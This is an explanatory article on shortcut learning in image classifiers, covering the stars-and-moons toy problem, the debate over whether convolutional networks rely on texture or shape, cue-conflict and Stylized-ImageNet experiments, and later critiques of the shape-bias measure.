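# Shortcut learning in image classifiers: texture, backgrounds and hospital markers

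## What is a shortcut, and why does an ordinary test not reveal it?

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when the cue it uses no longer goes with the label. An image classifier, a program that gives a picture a label such as "cow" or "pneumonia", can score very well on new pictures while using a cue its designers never meant it to use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many such cases. Networks label a cat with an elephant's skin texture as "elephant" and miss a cow because it stands on a beach, and one pneumonia detector had picked up on a metal token in the corner of hospital X-rays. Geirhos and colleagues argued that these seemingly separate faults are symptoms of one problem, which the usual way of testing a classifier cannot reveal.

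In this literature, a cue is any property of an image that carries information about the label, such as shape, texture, background or a text marker. The intended feature is the property the designers want the classifier to use, such as an animal's shape or the signs of disease.

### Training on labelled images

Most of these classifiers are convolutional networks. Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues (2018) noted in *Convolutional neural networks* that this design had become dominant in many computer vision tasks. A computer represents an image as a grid of numbers. A convolutional layer slides a small patch of adjustable numbers, the kernel, over the whole grid. At each position, the layer multiplies the kernel's numbers by the pixels underneath and adds up the products, so the sum is high where the image resembles the kernel's pattern. One kernel may respond to vertical edges, another to a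 patch of green. Further layers do the same to the output of earlier ones and can respond to larger, more complicated patterns. Pooling layers condense the result by keeping, say, the average or maximum of each region, and a last layer turns what remains into one score per class.

The network applies the same kernel at every position, so it doesn't need separate detectors for a dog on the left and a dog on the right. A fully connected network, an older and simpler design, doesn't share weights this way because each unit in its first layer has its own weight for every pixel.

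Training starts from random weights. The network scores a batch of training images, a loss function measures how far those scores are from the correct labels, and an optimiser adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. This process repeats over many batches. The pairs of images and labels are the only information the network receives about the task, so it can learn to use any property of the images that lowers the loss.

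The best-known source of such pairs is ImageNet, which a research team introduced in 2009. They scraped pictures from the web and paid online workers to confirm that each one contained the named object. Most studies use a subset, ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes, over a million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. This subset was made for a yearly competition that, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), drew more than fifty institutions. The test labels are not public, so researchers usually report accuracy on the validation images.

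### What a random split preserves

A network with enough weights can memorise its training images, so accuracy on those images is little evidence that it can classify new ones. The standard remedy is to shuffle the labelled images, train on one part and test on the rest. This is called a same-distribution test, or an i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) test. The test images are new, but they come from the same sources and were collected in the same way as the training images. The test detects memorisation, but any accidental pattern introduced by how the images were collected will be in the test set too.

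*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, has an example that can be illustrated with hypothetical numbers. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 photographs of waterbirds and 1,000 of landbirds. A photographer who signs pictures in the corner took 900 of the waterbird photographs, and none of the landbird photographs has a signature. A developer sets aside a random fifth of each class for testing. The signature will then appear on about 720 of the 800 waterbird photographs left for training and about 180 of the 200 in the test set. A rule that labels every signed picture a waterbird and every unsigned one a landbird gets 95% of the training images right and about 95% of the test images. Collecting a hundred times as many pictures from the same sources would not change these percentages.

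Exposing the rule requires a shifted test (an out-of-distribution, or o.o.d., test), in which cues relate to labels differently than in training. If half the images in each class carried a signature, the rule's accuracy would fall to 50%.

ImageNet's training and validation sets only approximate a random split. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, point out that ImageNet's makers collected the validation and test images up to three years after the training images, by a procedure meant to replicate the original one. The sets still differ. The "canoe" class consists mainly of canoes in the training set but entirely of kayaks in the validation set, and 34 of the 50 validation images of a "planetarium" show the same building in Buenos Aires. But nobody chose these differences to separate one cue from another, and both sets still reflect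 the habits of people who put photographs on the web. A good score on ImageNet's validation images is therefore weak evidence about which cues a network uses.

### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues built a toy problem in which all the cues are known. They made 4,000 training images of 200 by 200 pixels, half with a white star and half with a white moon. The stars always sat in the top right or bottom left quarter, the moons in the top left or bottom right. A classifier can tell them apart by at least three rules: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or location.

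A fully connected network with three layers labelled every training image correctly and easily classified new images with the same layout. Geirhos and colleagues then tested it on 2,000 images in which stars and moons could appear anywhere. Accuracy fell to 51.0%, about chance level, because the network had learned where stars appeared in the training images. This is unsurprising given its design, since a star in one corner and the same star in another corner feed into entirely different weights, and nothing built into the network connects the two.

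In a footnote, Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network "would be prevented from taking this shortcut by design". Theirs scored 100% on both the training images and the images with random positions. This result does not rule out other shortcuts, because the test varied only position. The stars were still larger than the moons, so a network that counted white pixels would also have passed.

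The footnote does not hold for convolutional networks in general either. In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) trained small networks to tell whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. In training, one class always appeared near the top of the image and the other near the bottom, which should not matter to a network that ignores location. With the usual margin of zeros around the image, accuracy was 99.8% when the test images kept this arrangement and 8.4% when they swapped it. Without a margin, accuracy fell from 100.0% to 0.2%, far below chance, because location now indicated the wrong class in nearly every image. Near the edges, parts of the kernel never reach certain pixels, so the response depends on the distance to the border. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) later explained how information about position can survive even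 the averaging step near the end of a network.

Kayhan and van Gemert also tried a border treatment that removes the location cue. The network with this treatment scored 89.7% on both tests. Anyone choosing among the three networks by the same-distribution test alone would have ranked it last.

### Four sets of rules

Geirhos and colleagues used the stars-and-moons toy problem to sort decision rules into four nested sets. The largest contains all possible rules, including useless ones such as "answer 'star' whenever there is a white pixel", which calls every image a star. The second contains the rules that fit the training data, and the third contains those that also pass a test drawn from the same distribution. The fourth, the intended solution, still works when the test distribution shifts. The table applies these sets to the toy problem, with one column for a test that varies only position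 and one for a test that varies only size.

| Rule | Training images | Same-distribution test | Random positions | Random sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any white pixel means "star" | chance | chance | chance | chance |
| Memorised list of training images | correct | chance | chance | chance |
| Location | correct | correct | chance | correct |
| Number of white pixels | correct | correct | correct | fails |
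| Shape | correct | correct | correct | correct |

The memorised list is a case of overfitting. It fits the training images but fails on new images of the same kind, and an ordinary test is designed to detect that failure. Location and pixel count are shortcuts. Each relies on a real regularity that holds for every new image from the same source, so each scores perfectly on the ordinary test. The last two columns also show why a single shifted test is not enough, since each shortcut passes the test designed to expose the other.

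A cue can be useful for predicting a label without being part of the label's definition. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. Both follow the phase of the moon and neither causes the other, yet a model that predicted the tides from the brightness of the night might do reasonably well, because the connection is stable. Similarly, Kayhan and van Gemert think a network should use location where it truly tells two classes apart, since photographs tend to have the sky at the top and sofas near the bottom. A cue becomes a problem when it no longer predicts the label under conditions the designers care about, but the model still relies on it.

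The designers decide which conditions those are. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts* observes that if someone wanted to sort the bird photographs by habitat, the water would be the relevant feature and the bird's characteristics the misleading one. Both projects could use the same images and most of the same labels. "Intended" thus refers to a purpose, which no analysis of the data alone can identify. The network cannot identify it either, because in the toy problem location fits the training images exactly as well as shape does.

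Researchers do not agree on what the purpose should be. Bell and Wang examined how 287 machine-learning papers explain what is wrong with a spurious correlation. The most common complaint, found in 126 papers, was that it does not generalise to new data. The other complaints were that the cue is irrelevant to the task (104 papers), that using it does harm (80) and that a human would not use it (53), and a paper could count more than once. Only 12 relied on causation, which is how statisticians define the term. Bell and Wang also note that no rule generalises to every possible set of data, so the most common complaint is incomplete until someone specifies which data they mean. For a hospital's metal token the distinction hardly matters, since all four complaints apply. Texture is a harder case because fur is a real property of a cat, and a rule that relies on it may hold for most photographs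 of cats. A good part of the objection to texture is therefore that people do not recognise cats that way.

### A score for ranking

Medical studies often report AUC ("area under the curve") instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. *Paired evaluation of machine-learning models characterizes effects of confounders and outliers* explains that it can be estimated by counting pairs. Suppose a model scores two patients with pneumonia 0.9 and 0.4, and two patients without it 0.6 and 0.2. Of the four possible pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without, the model ranks three correctly and one incorrectly (0.4 and 0.6), so the AUC is 3/4, or 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

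AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so researchers do not have to choose a cut-off between "sick" and "healthy". Like accuracy, however, it does not show what a model bases its scores on. If some mark on the film happened to accompany the disease in these four patients, a model that scored films by the mark alone would reach an AUC of 1.

### Rats, a horse and some older names

Animals also learn shortcuts, and comparative psychologists call this unintended cue learning. Geirhos and colleagues relay an anecdote, from a conversation in the early 1990s, about rats that seemed to learn their way through a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls. This was odd because rats have only crude colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell. A better-known example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand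 human language but was responding to slight changes in his questioners' faces. He could not answer when he could not see them.

"Clever Hans behaviour", named after the horse, is one of several terms that overlap with "shortcut". "Dataset bias" is an older term that puts the fault in the collection of images. "Spurious correlation" comes from statistics, where *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) describes it as a relationship between two variables that is coincidental or due to an external variable. Machine learning researchers use the term more loosely. *The Clever Hans Mirage* defines a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the label. *Navigating Shortcuts* disputes this definition because a spurious cue can match the label perfectly in a given dataset, as location does for the stars and moons.

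*Navigating Shortcuts* also distinguishes spurious correlations from shortcuts, which many papers conflate. A spurious correlation is a fact about data, and a shortcut exists only when a model bases its decisions on one. If most of the cows in a training set have grass behind them, researchers still have to show that the model's answers depend on the grass before they can call it a shortcut.

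## Do convolutional networks recognise objects by texture rather than by shape?

In an ordinary photograph, a cat's outline and fur appear together, so we can't tell from the answer "cat" which of the two a network used. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) describes two competing hypotheses. According to the shape hypothesis, early layers detect edges, later layers combine the edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and the last layers recognise a car from its parts. According to the texture hypothesis, a network relies mainly on local surface patterns, and the object's overall shape matters less. Most researchers at the time assumed the shape hypothesis. It also matched what psychologists knew about people, who rely mainly on shape and can recognise an animal in a line drawing or a cave painting.

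### Early evidence for shape

In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) found that networks trained only to name objects in photographs became sensitive to very small differences in shape. The networks also accounted for human shape judgements on several sets of test images where earlier models had mostly failed.

A year later, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, borrowed a test from research on how children learn words. A child who learns a new name for an object tends to extend it to other things of the same shape. Ritter and colleagues compared a picture of an object, such as a silver tuning fork, with one picture that matched its shape (a black tuning fork) and one that matched its colour (a silver guitar capo). They then checked which match was closer to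 the original in the features of a network trained on ImageNet. The shape match was closer in 68% of cases on pictures from a psychology laboratory and in 97% on pictures from the web.

These percentages compare shape with colour, not with texture, so a network with a high score could still rely more on texture than on shape. Ritter and colleagues also found that the preference for shape over colour varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random starting weights, although all of them classified images about equally well.

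### Texture without arrangement

The case for texture grew partly out of a method for generating pictures. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, wanted a numerical description of a texture that ignores where in the image anything is. They passed an image through VGG-19, a convolutional network with 19 layers. Each kernel in a layer produces a map of its responses across the image. For every pair of kernels *i* and *j*, Gatys and colleagues multiplied the two responses at each position *k* and added up the products:

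G(*i*, *j*) = Σ F(*i*, *k*) × F(*j*, *k*), summed over all positions *k*

The sum is large when two patterns tend to occur in the same places, as black stripes and orange fur do on a tiger. Shuffling the positions in both maps in the same way doesn't change it. The full table of these sums is called a Gram matrix. To make a new sample of a texture, Gatys and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the Gram matrices matched those of the original. When they did this with a photograph of an object, the result kept small pieces of the scene but lost their arrangement.

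They then trained a linear classifier to name the objects in ImageNet from the Gram matrix of a late layer. It reached 87.7% top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the five highest-scoring ones. The complete network reached 88.6%, so discarding the spatial arrangement lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. But kernels in late layers respond to large regions of the image, so a Gram matrix can still retain information about large parts of an object.

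In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) limited the size of the regions directly by modifying ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, so that no unit could combine information from an area larger than a small square patch. The resulting BagNet scores every patch separately for each of the 1,000 classes and averages the scores over the image. It has no information about how the patches fit together, so a picture of five loose wheels would give it more evidence for a bicycle than a picture of a bicycle.

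BagNets reached 87.6% top-5 accuracy with patches of 33 by 33 pixels. They reached 80.5% with patches of 17 by 17 pixels, about as good as AlexNet, the network that made deep learning dominant in the ImageNet competition. Geirhos and colleagues report 70.0% for patches of 9 by 9 pixels, each covering about a six-hundredth of the image.

Because the scores add up, it is easy to find out which patches matter. Brendel and Bethge found that their networks often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, since people who catch a tench like to be photographed holding it. The networks identified flamingos by their beaks, which led to confusion with storks. A beak is a small shape rather than a texture in the everyday sense, so evidence can be local without being a surface pattern, which complicates the choice between the two hypotheses.

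BagNets show that local evidence is enough to do well on ImageNet, but not that ordinary networks rely on it. To look for similarities between the two, Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs with a texture-synthesis method, which made many of them hard for people to recognise. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. However, the scrambling method preserves the statistics of a VGG network's layers, and it does not work for ResNets. They also covered up several parts of an image, first one at a time and then together. In VGG-16, parts more than 30 pixels apart had nearly independent effects on the score, as they do in a BagNet. Deeper networks combined distant parts more.

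### Otters, aeroplanes and scrambled camels

A more direct test gives a network the shape of one object and the texture of another. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, filled 40 silhouettes with the surface of a different object, such as an aeroplane covered in otter fur, and showed them to VGG-19. The network assigned a higher probability to the texture's class in 23 images and to the shape's class in 17. The shape's class had the higher probability for 14 of the 20 artefacts but only 3 of the 20 animals.

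Many of these images confused the network. Its first choice was the correct shape in 5 cases and the correct texture in 4, and it labelled the otter-skinned aeroplane a hatchet. Misleading or absent texture also caused errors. When Baker and colleagues tested VGG-19 and AlexNet on 20 glass figurines and 40 outline drawings, neither network's first choice was correct for any of them. VGG-19 did better on plain black silhouettes, with the right class among its top five choices for 20 out of 40, so it almost certainly used contours in some way.

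Baker and colleagues suspected that VGG-19 used short stretches of contour but not the whole outline. They took six silhouettes that the network had classified correctly, including a camel and a violin, and rearranged their parts. The network still ranked the correct class in its top five for five of the six, while people who saw the rearranged figures for one second identified only 23%. When the researchers instead kept the overall outline but made its edge jagged, the network failed and people had no difficulty. Six images are a small sample, but the two manipulations had opposite effects on people and the network. The results suggest a third possibility, that networks use shape, but only on a small scale.

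### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos and colleagues carried out a much larger comparison of networks and people. They used 16 everyday categories from an earlier study, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018). ImageNet has separate classes for more than a hundred breeds of dog, but most people shown a German shepherd will just say "dog". The researchers therefore grouped ImageNet's narrow classes into broader ones such as dog, cat, car, bottle and chair, so a network's answer of "tabby cat" counts as "cat".

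Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 pictures of objects on a white background, ten per category, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For animals, the texture pictures were close-ups of skin or fur. Man-made objects such as bottles and clocks have no typical surface, so the researchers used pictures of many copies crowded together. They kept only pictures that all four networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) classified correctly. Otherwise a network might ignore a texture simply because it couldn't recognise that texture.

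People and networks both did well on the original pictures, on greyscale versions and on the textures. The networks were much less accurate than people on black silhouettes, and the gap was wider still on edge drawings. This fits the texture hypothesis, but the networks may instead have struggled because they had trained on photographs, and a drawing differs from a photograph in many ways besides its lack of texture.

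The main experiment therefore used images whose shape and texture came from different classes. Geirhos and colleagues made these cue-conflict images by style transfer, an extension of the texture-synthesis method described above. A program adjusts an image until its texture statistics match one picture while its layout stays close to that of another. The cat with an elephant's skin from the previous section is one example. The full set had five images for each of the 256 combinations of shape and texture category, 1,280 in all. Geirhos and colleagues calculated the bias without the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category.

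People viewed the images in a dark cabin, with their heads on a chin rest. Each image appeared briefly, followed by a noise mask for 200 milliseconds. The mask limits how long the brain can keep processing an image through feedback from later visual areas to earlier ones. The networks have no such feedback, so the mask makes the comparison fairer. The paper's main text gives the image exposure as 300 milliseconds and its appendix as 200, and only the shorter figure fits the stated length of a trial. After the mask, participants had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. They were told that there was no right or wrong answer.

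The study had 97 participants and 48,560 trials across nine experiments. The main cue-conflict experiment had ten participants and 12,800 trials. Among answers that named either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. All four networks favoured texture, though AlexNet only modestly.

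Several control experiments support the contrast with people. When Geirhos and colleagues told a new group to ignore the textures, the answers hardly changed, which suggests that people go by shape without being asked to. Another group, told to ignore the shapes, still gave many shape answers. A network trained on Open Images, another large collection of photographs, showed a preference for texture similar to that of the networks trained on ImageNet. The networks' preference was weaker when the researchers filled silhouettes with textures, as Baker and colleagues had done, so the size of the effect depends partly on how the images are made.

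The experiment shows that when style transfer combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, these networks, unlike people, usually classify the image by its texture. It does not measure how much each cue contributes in a normal photograph, where the two agree. It also does not fully separate texture from small-scale shape, because a picture of crowded bottles contains the outlines of bottles. Later papers dispute what the result means and what causes it, and *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) rejects the conclusion outright.

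### The shape-bias score

The percentages above are values of a measure called shape bias, which later studies adopted:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a ResNet-50 that classified 11.7% of the cue-conflict images by shape and 48.4% by texture. Its shape bias is therefore 11.7 ÷ (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%. The other 39.9% of images, which it assigned to some third category, are excluded from the score.

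Because the score leaves out so many answers, the network with a shape bias of 19.5% recognised the shape in fewer than one in eight images, not in a fifth of them. The score also doesn't measure how well a network handles the images overall. A program that picked one of the 16 categories at random would name the shape and the texture equally often, so its shape bias would be about 50%, higher than that of any of the four networks above.

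A network's shape-bias score can also rise solely because it gives fewer texture answers. Hermann and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained mainly to tell which way up a photograph was. The second network had a higher shape bias, 32.3% against 21.9%, but named the correct shape only slightly more often, on 14.2% of images against 13.5%. Its score was higher mainly because it gave texture answers on 29.8% of images, against 48.2% for the ordinary network. Shape-bias scores are therefore best read alongside the percentages of shape and texture answers.

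### Training on repainted photographs

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks learn texture because it helps predict the class in ImageNet. To test this, they made Stylized-ImageNet, a version in which texture no longer predicts the class. A fast style-transfer program gave each image the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. Two lemurs might take on the styles of different paintings, but both would roughly keep their outlines. The cue-conflict images had been made with a different program, so a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet could not do well on them merely by getting used to one style-transfer technique.

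Training ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet raised its shape bias from 22% to 81% without any change to its design. Convolutional networks of this kind can therefore classify by shape, and the result suggests that training data explains much of their bias towards texture.

BagNets provided a check on whether the repainting had removed the local cues. The table gives top-5 accuracy in per cent. Each column heading lists the training images first and the test images second.

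| Network | ImageNet, ImageNet | ImageNet, Stylized | Stylized, Stylized | Stylized, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 16.4 | 79.0 | 82.6 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4 | 4.2 | 48.9 | 53.0 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3 | 2.5 | 29.3 | 32.6 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

The accuracy of the BagNet with the smallest patches fell from 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet to 10.0% on the stylised version, even though it had trained on stylised images. The accuracy of ResNet-50, which can combine distant parts of an image, fell far less. Small patches evidently don't work well for classifying stylised images.

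The second column is a shifted test in the sense of the previous section. The objects are the same, but texture no longer predicts the label, and the accuracy of a normally trained ResNet-50 drops from 92.9% to 16.4%. By that measure, the network's reliance on local texture is a shortcut. However, repainting also alters colours and fine edges, which may account for some of the drop.

In the opposite direction, the network trained on stylised images still reached 82.6% on ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues took this as a sign that shape-based features carry over well. However, according to the paper's appendix, they started the stylised training from a network already trained on ImageNet, because this gave better results than starting from random weights. Some of the 82.6% may therefore reflect what the network had already learned from ordinary photographs.

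### Did shape make the networks more robust?

The paper's full title adds that increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness. The evidence for this is more mixed than the evidence that training can change the bias. Training only on stylised images lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet from 76.1% to 60.2%, counting only the network's first choice. Training on stylised and ordinary images together gave 74.6%. A further round of training on ordinary images raised that to 76.7%, slightly above the network trained only on ordinary images.

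Geirhos and colleagues also used the networks as the basis for an object detector, which draws a box around each object and names it. The detector based on the normal network scored 70.7 out of 100 on a standard measure, and the one based on the network trained only on stylised images scored 70.6. Only training on both stylised and ordinary images helped, raising the score to 74.0, and to 75.1 after a further round on ordinary images. If a preference for shape were enough to improve detection, training only on stylised images should have helped too. The combined training set was also twice as large as either of its parts.

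Training only on stylised images gave mixed results on distorted images. The resulting network was more accurate than the normal one under added noise, reduced contrast and most other distortions, though not blur, and it came close to human accuracy without having trained on any of these distortions. But on ImageNet-C, which covers 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, fog and compression errors, its average error score was 77.3, slightly worse than the normal network's 76.7. Training on both stylised and normal images lowered the score to 69.3 and reduced errors on 13 of the 15 kinds.

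Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, tested whether shape bias caused such gains. Stylising images makes texture uninformative, but it also exposes the network to a wide variety of colours and surfaces, and either change might help. To separate these effects, they trained small ResNets on 20 ImageNet classes. One network started with stylised images and another with edge maps, which show an object's contours in black and white and contain no texture. Both then continued training with ordinary photographs mixed in.

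Training on edge maps increased the preference for shape at least as much as training on stylised images did. On a set of cue-conflict images, a normal network gave 63 shape answers, the stylised network 144 and the edge-map network 155. Stylised images also made networks considerably more robust, but edge maps brought no consistent gain in robustness. The most robust network was trained on stylised edge maps with the original photograph laid over them, which restored the texture and sharply reduced the network's shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that the variety of styles makes a network robust and that the greater shape bias is only a by-product.

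## Is the texture bias real, and what causes it?

Geirhos and colleagues turned a texture-biased network into a shape-biased one by repainting its training images. This left open why training on ordinary photographs produces a texture bias. The cause could be the convolutional design, which builds everything up from small patches, or the training data, including how researchers crop and alter photographs before training. Hermann and colleagues tried to separate these two possible causes.

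### Learning shape when shape is the label

They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on images that each had a shape label and a texture label. One copy of each network learned to name the shape and another to name the texture. If convolution made shape hard to learn, the copy that learned shape should have needed more images or more training than the copy that learned texture.

Some of the images were large letters made of small copies of another letter, such as an H built from little Fs, with the large letter as the "shape" and the small one as the "texture". The comparison is fairer than with the cue-conflict images because the two letters differ only in scale. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet did so with fewer images and less training. A convolutional network can evidently learn shape fairly easily when it is trained to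 classify images by shape.

### Crops, colours and blur

In standard ImageNet training, a program cuts a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of each photograph and resizes it. A small crop of a cat may contain fur and no outline, so texture is the more dependable cue. When Hermann and colleagues trained networks on centre crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, and shape bias also rose in three other networks. But ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 70.7%, and all four networks still preferred texture.

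The researchers then distorted the colours of the training images, blurred them or added noise, applying each change to a random half of the images. They did this because photographs on the web are mostly well lit, whereas people see objects in all sorts of conditions. In the table, each row keeps the changes from the rows above it, and all figures are percentages.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on sketches |
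|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| + colour distortion | 25.8 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| + blur | 30.7 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| + noise | 36.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
| + changes to 75% of images | 55.2 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
| + three times as much training | 62.2 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

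Shape answers more than tripled, so the score did not rise only because the network gave fewer texture answers. The sketch results in the last column are less encouraging, because most of the gain came with colour distortion, and accuracy then stayed near 30% while shape bias rose from 36% to 62%.

Changing the training task or the architecture mattered less. A network trained without labels to recognise altered versions of the same photograph had a shape bias of 37.0%. A network trained with labels on the same alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably explain the first network's shape bias better than its task does. A ResNet-50 with every convolution replaced by attention, which weights nearby positions by their content, had a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the convolutional version.

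### Shape information that the output ignores

A network that labels a cat with elephant skin "elephant" may still encode the cat's shape. To test this, Hermann and colleagues froze networks trained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier to identify the shape or the texture of cue-conflict images from the activity in a hidden layer. With 16 categories, guessing would be 6.25% accurate. Using AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifier identified shape with 77.9% accuracy and texture with 65.6%. In ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Accuracy for shape then fell in the layers closest to the output.

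Mummadi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They took a network trained on ordinary photographs and used stylised images to retrain only the numbers that rescale and shift each feature, leaving every kernel unchanged. The network then classified 130 of 400 cue-conflict images by shape, up from 63. It had apparently already learned features that respond to shape but had given them little weight.

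### Changing how well texture predicts the label

Cropping and blurring change many things at once, so they are indirect evidence that the bias arises because texture is useful. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied that usefulness directly in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. They assigned a texture to each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and laid a faint texture over every picture. The texture matched the picture's class 10% of the time (chance level) in one version and 75% in another.

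Two convolutional networks classified pictures of objects overlaid with a texture from the wrong class. When the textures in training had matched the object's class only at chance level, the networks named the object in 30.5% of these pictures and the texture in 6.8%. When the training textures had matched 75% of the time, they named the object in 8.8% and the texture in 74.7%. The networks trained with chance-level textures then saw images in which texture strongly predicted the class. After only one more pass through such images, they named the texture 82.7% of the time, and after 48 passes they always did.

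In a simpler task with drawn shapes, a small vision transformer also learned to rely on texture. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses attention to combine information from all of them, so reliance on a predictive texture is not limited to convolutional networks. But the texture overlays are artificial and don't show how well texture predicts the class in ImageNet.

### Three objections to the cue-conflict test

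All the shape-bias figures above come from the cue-conflict images, which Burgert and colleagues argue are a poor way to measure the bias. They object that the supposed textures also contain colours and pieces of shape, as the crowded bottles do. They also point out that the texture covers the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence over the whole image receives more evidence for the texture's class. Geirhos and colleagues found a weaker bias when they filled silhouettes with texture, which is consistent with this second objection.

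The last objection is that participants clicked on silhouette icons, which may have nudged unsure people towards shape. Another reason to distrust the human score of 96% is that participants told to go by texture named the correct texture only 14.2% of the time, as Hermann and colleagues found when they reanalysed those trials.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, showed cue-conflict images to 88 people. The participants' agreement with one another was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People may therefore have chosen the shape partly because they couldn't make out the texture. The networks often could, so this difference between people and networks is more one of ability than of preference.

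The test also doesn't measure how much a network relies on each cue in a normal photograph, since when cues conflict, the network may classify by one merely because it is more conspicuous. Burgert and colleagues therefore propose removing one cue at a time and measuring the remaining accuracy.

### Removing one cue at a time

They chose 50 photographs for each of 16 everyday categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths fine variation but keeps strong edges. They suppressed overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up the shape of smaller parts, which they call local shape. Twenty people saw the same images for 200 milliseconds each and answered by clicking written category names. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage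 of accuracy on the originals.

| | Texture suppressed | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98 | 97 | 76 |
| ResNet-50, plain training | 80 | 83 | 28 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87 | 94 | 62 |
| Vision transformer | 92 | 93 | 64 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95 | 96 | 76 |

Breaking up small parts of the images reduced the plain ResNet-50's performance far more than smoothing away texture did, and Burgert and colleagues concluded that the model relies mainly on local shape. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions, came closest to human results.

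The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, so the rise from 28% to 62% comes from training. Burgert and colleagues note that some of it may occur because modern training often includes pictures with pieces cut out or pasted in, which resemble the test images.

The 80% figure for texture partly reflects the choice of images and categories. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average was 62% with texture suppressed and 24% with local shape suppressed. Suppressing local shape still did more harm, but texture matters considerably more when a network must tell dog breeds apart. It also matters more for some kinds of image. Smoothing away texture substantially reduced accuracy on overhead photographs, where a class may be "farmland" or "beach".

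### Unequal doses

Comparing the accuracy lost under two treatments is fair only if the treatments are equally severe. Burgert and colleagues scored how much of each cue their treatments left, with 1 meaning no change. At nearly the same setting as in the main experiment, the filter left 0.52 of the texture, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left 0.18 of the shape. So the network may have lost more accuracy from shuffling because shuffling removed more of the shape than the filter removed of the texture.

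These scores are not on a common scale either. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, point out that moving a picture sideways by five pixels sharply lowers its shape score, although nobody would have more trouble recognising the object. They propose to measure instead how much harder a treatment makes it to tell the categories apart. They describe each image by a fixed set of hand-designed features and calculate

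J = spread between categories ÷ spread within categories

damage = 1 − J(altered images) ÷ J(original images)

Damage of 0 means the categories are as easy to separate as before. Jiang and colleagues blurred images to suppress texture and warped them like rubber to suppress shape, each at many strengths. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy under blur than under warping. By this test, the networks rely more on texture than on shape after all.

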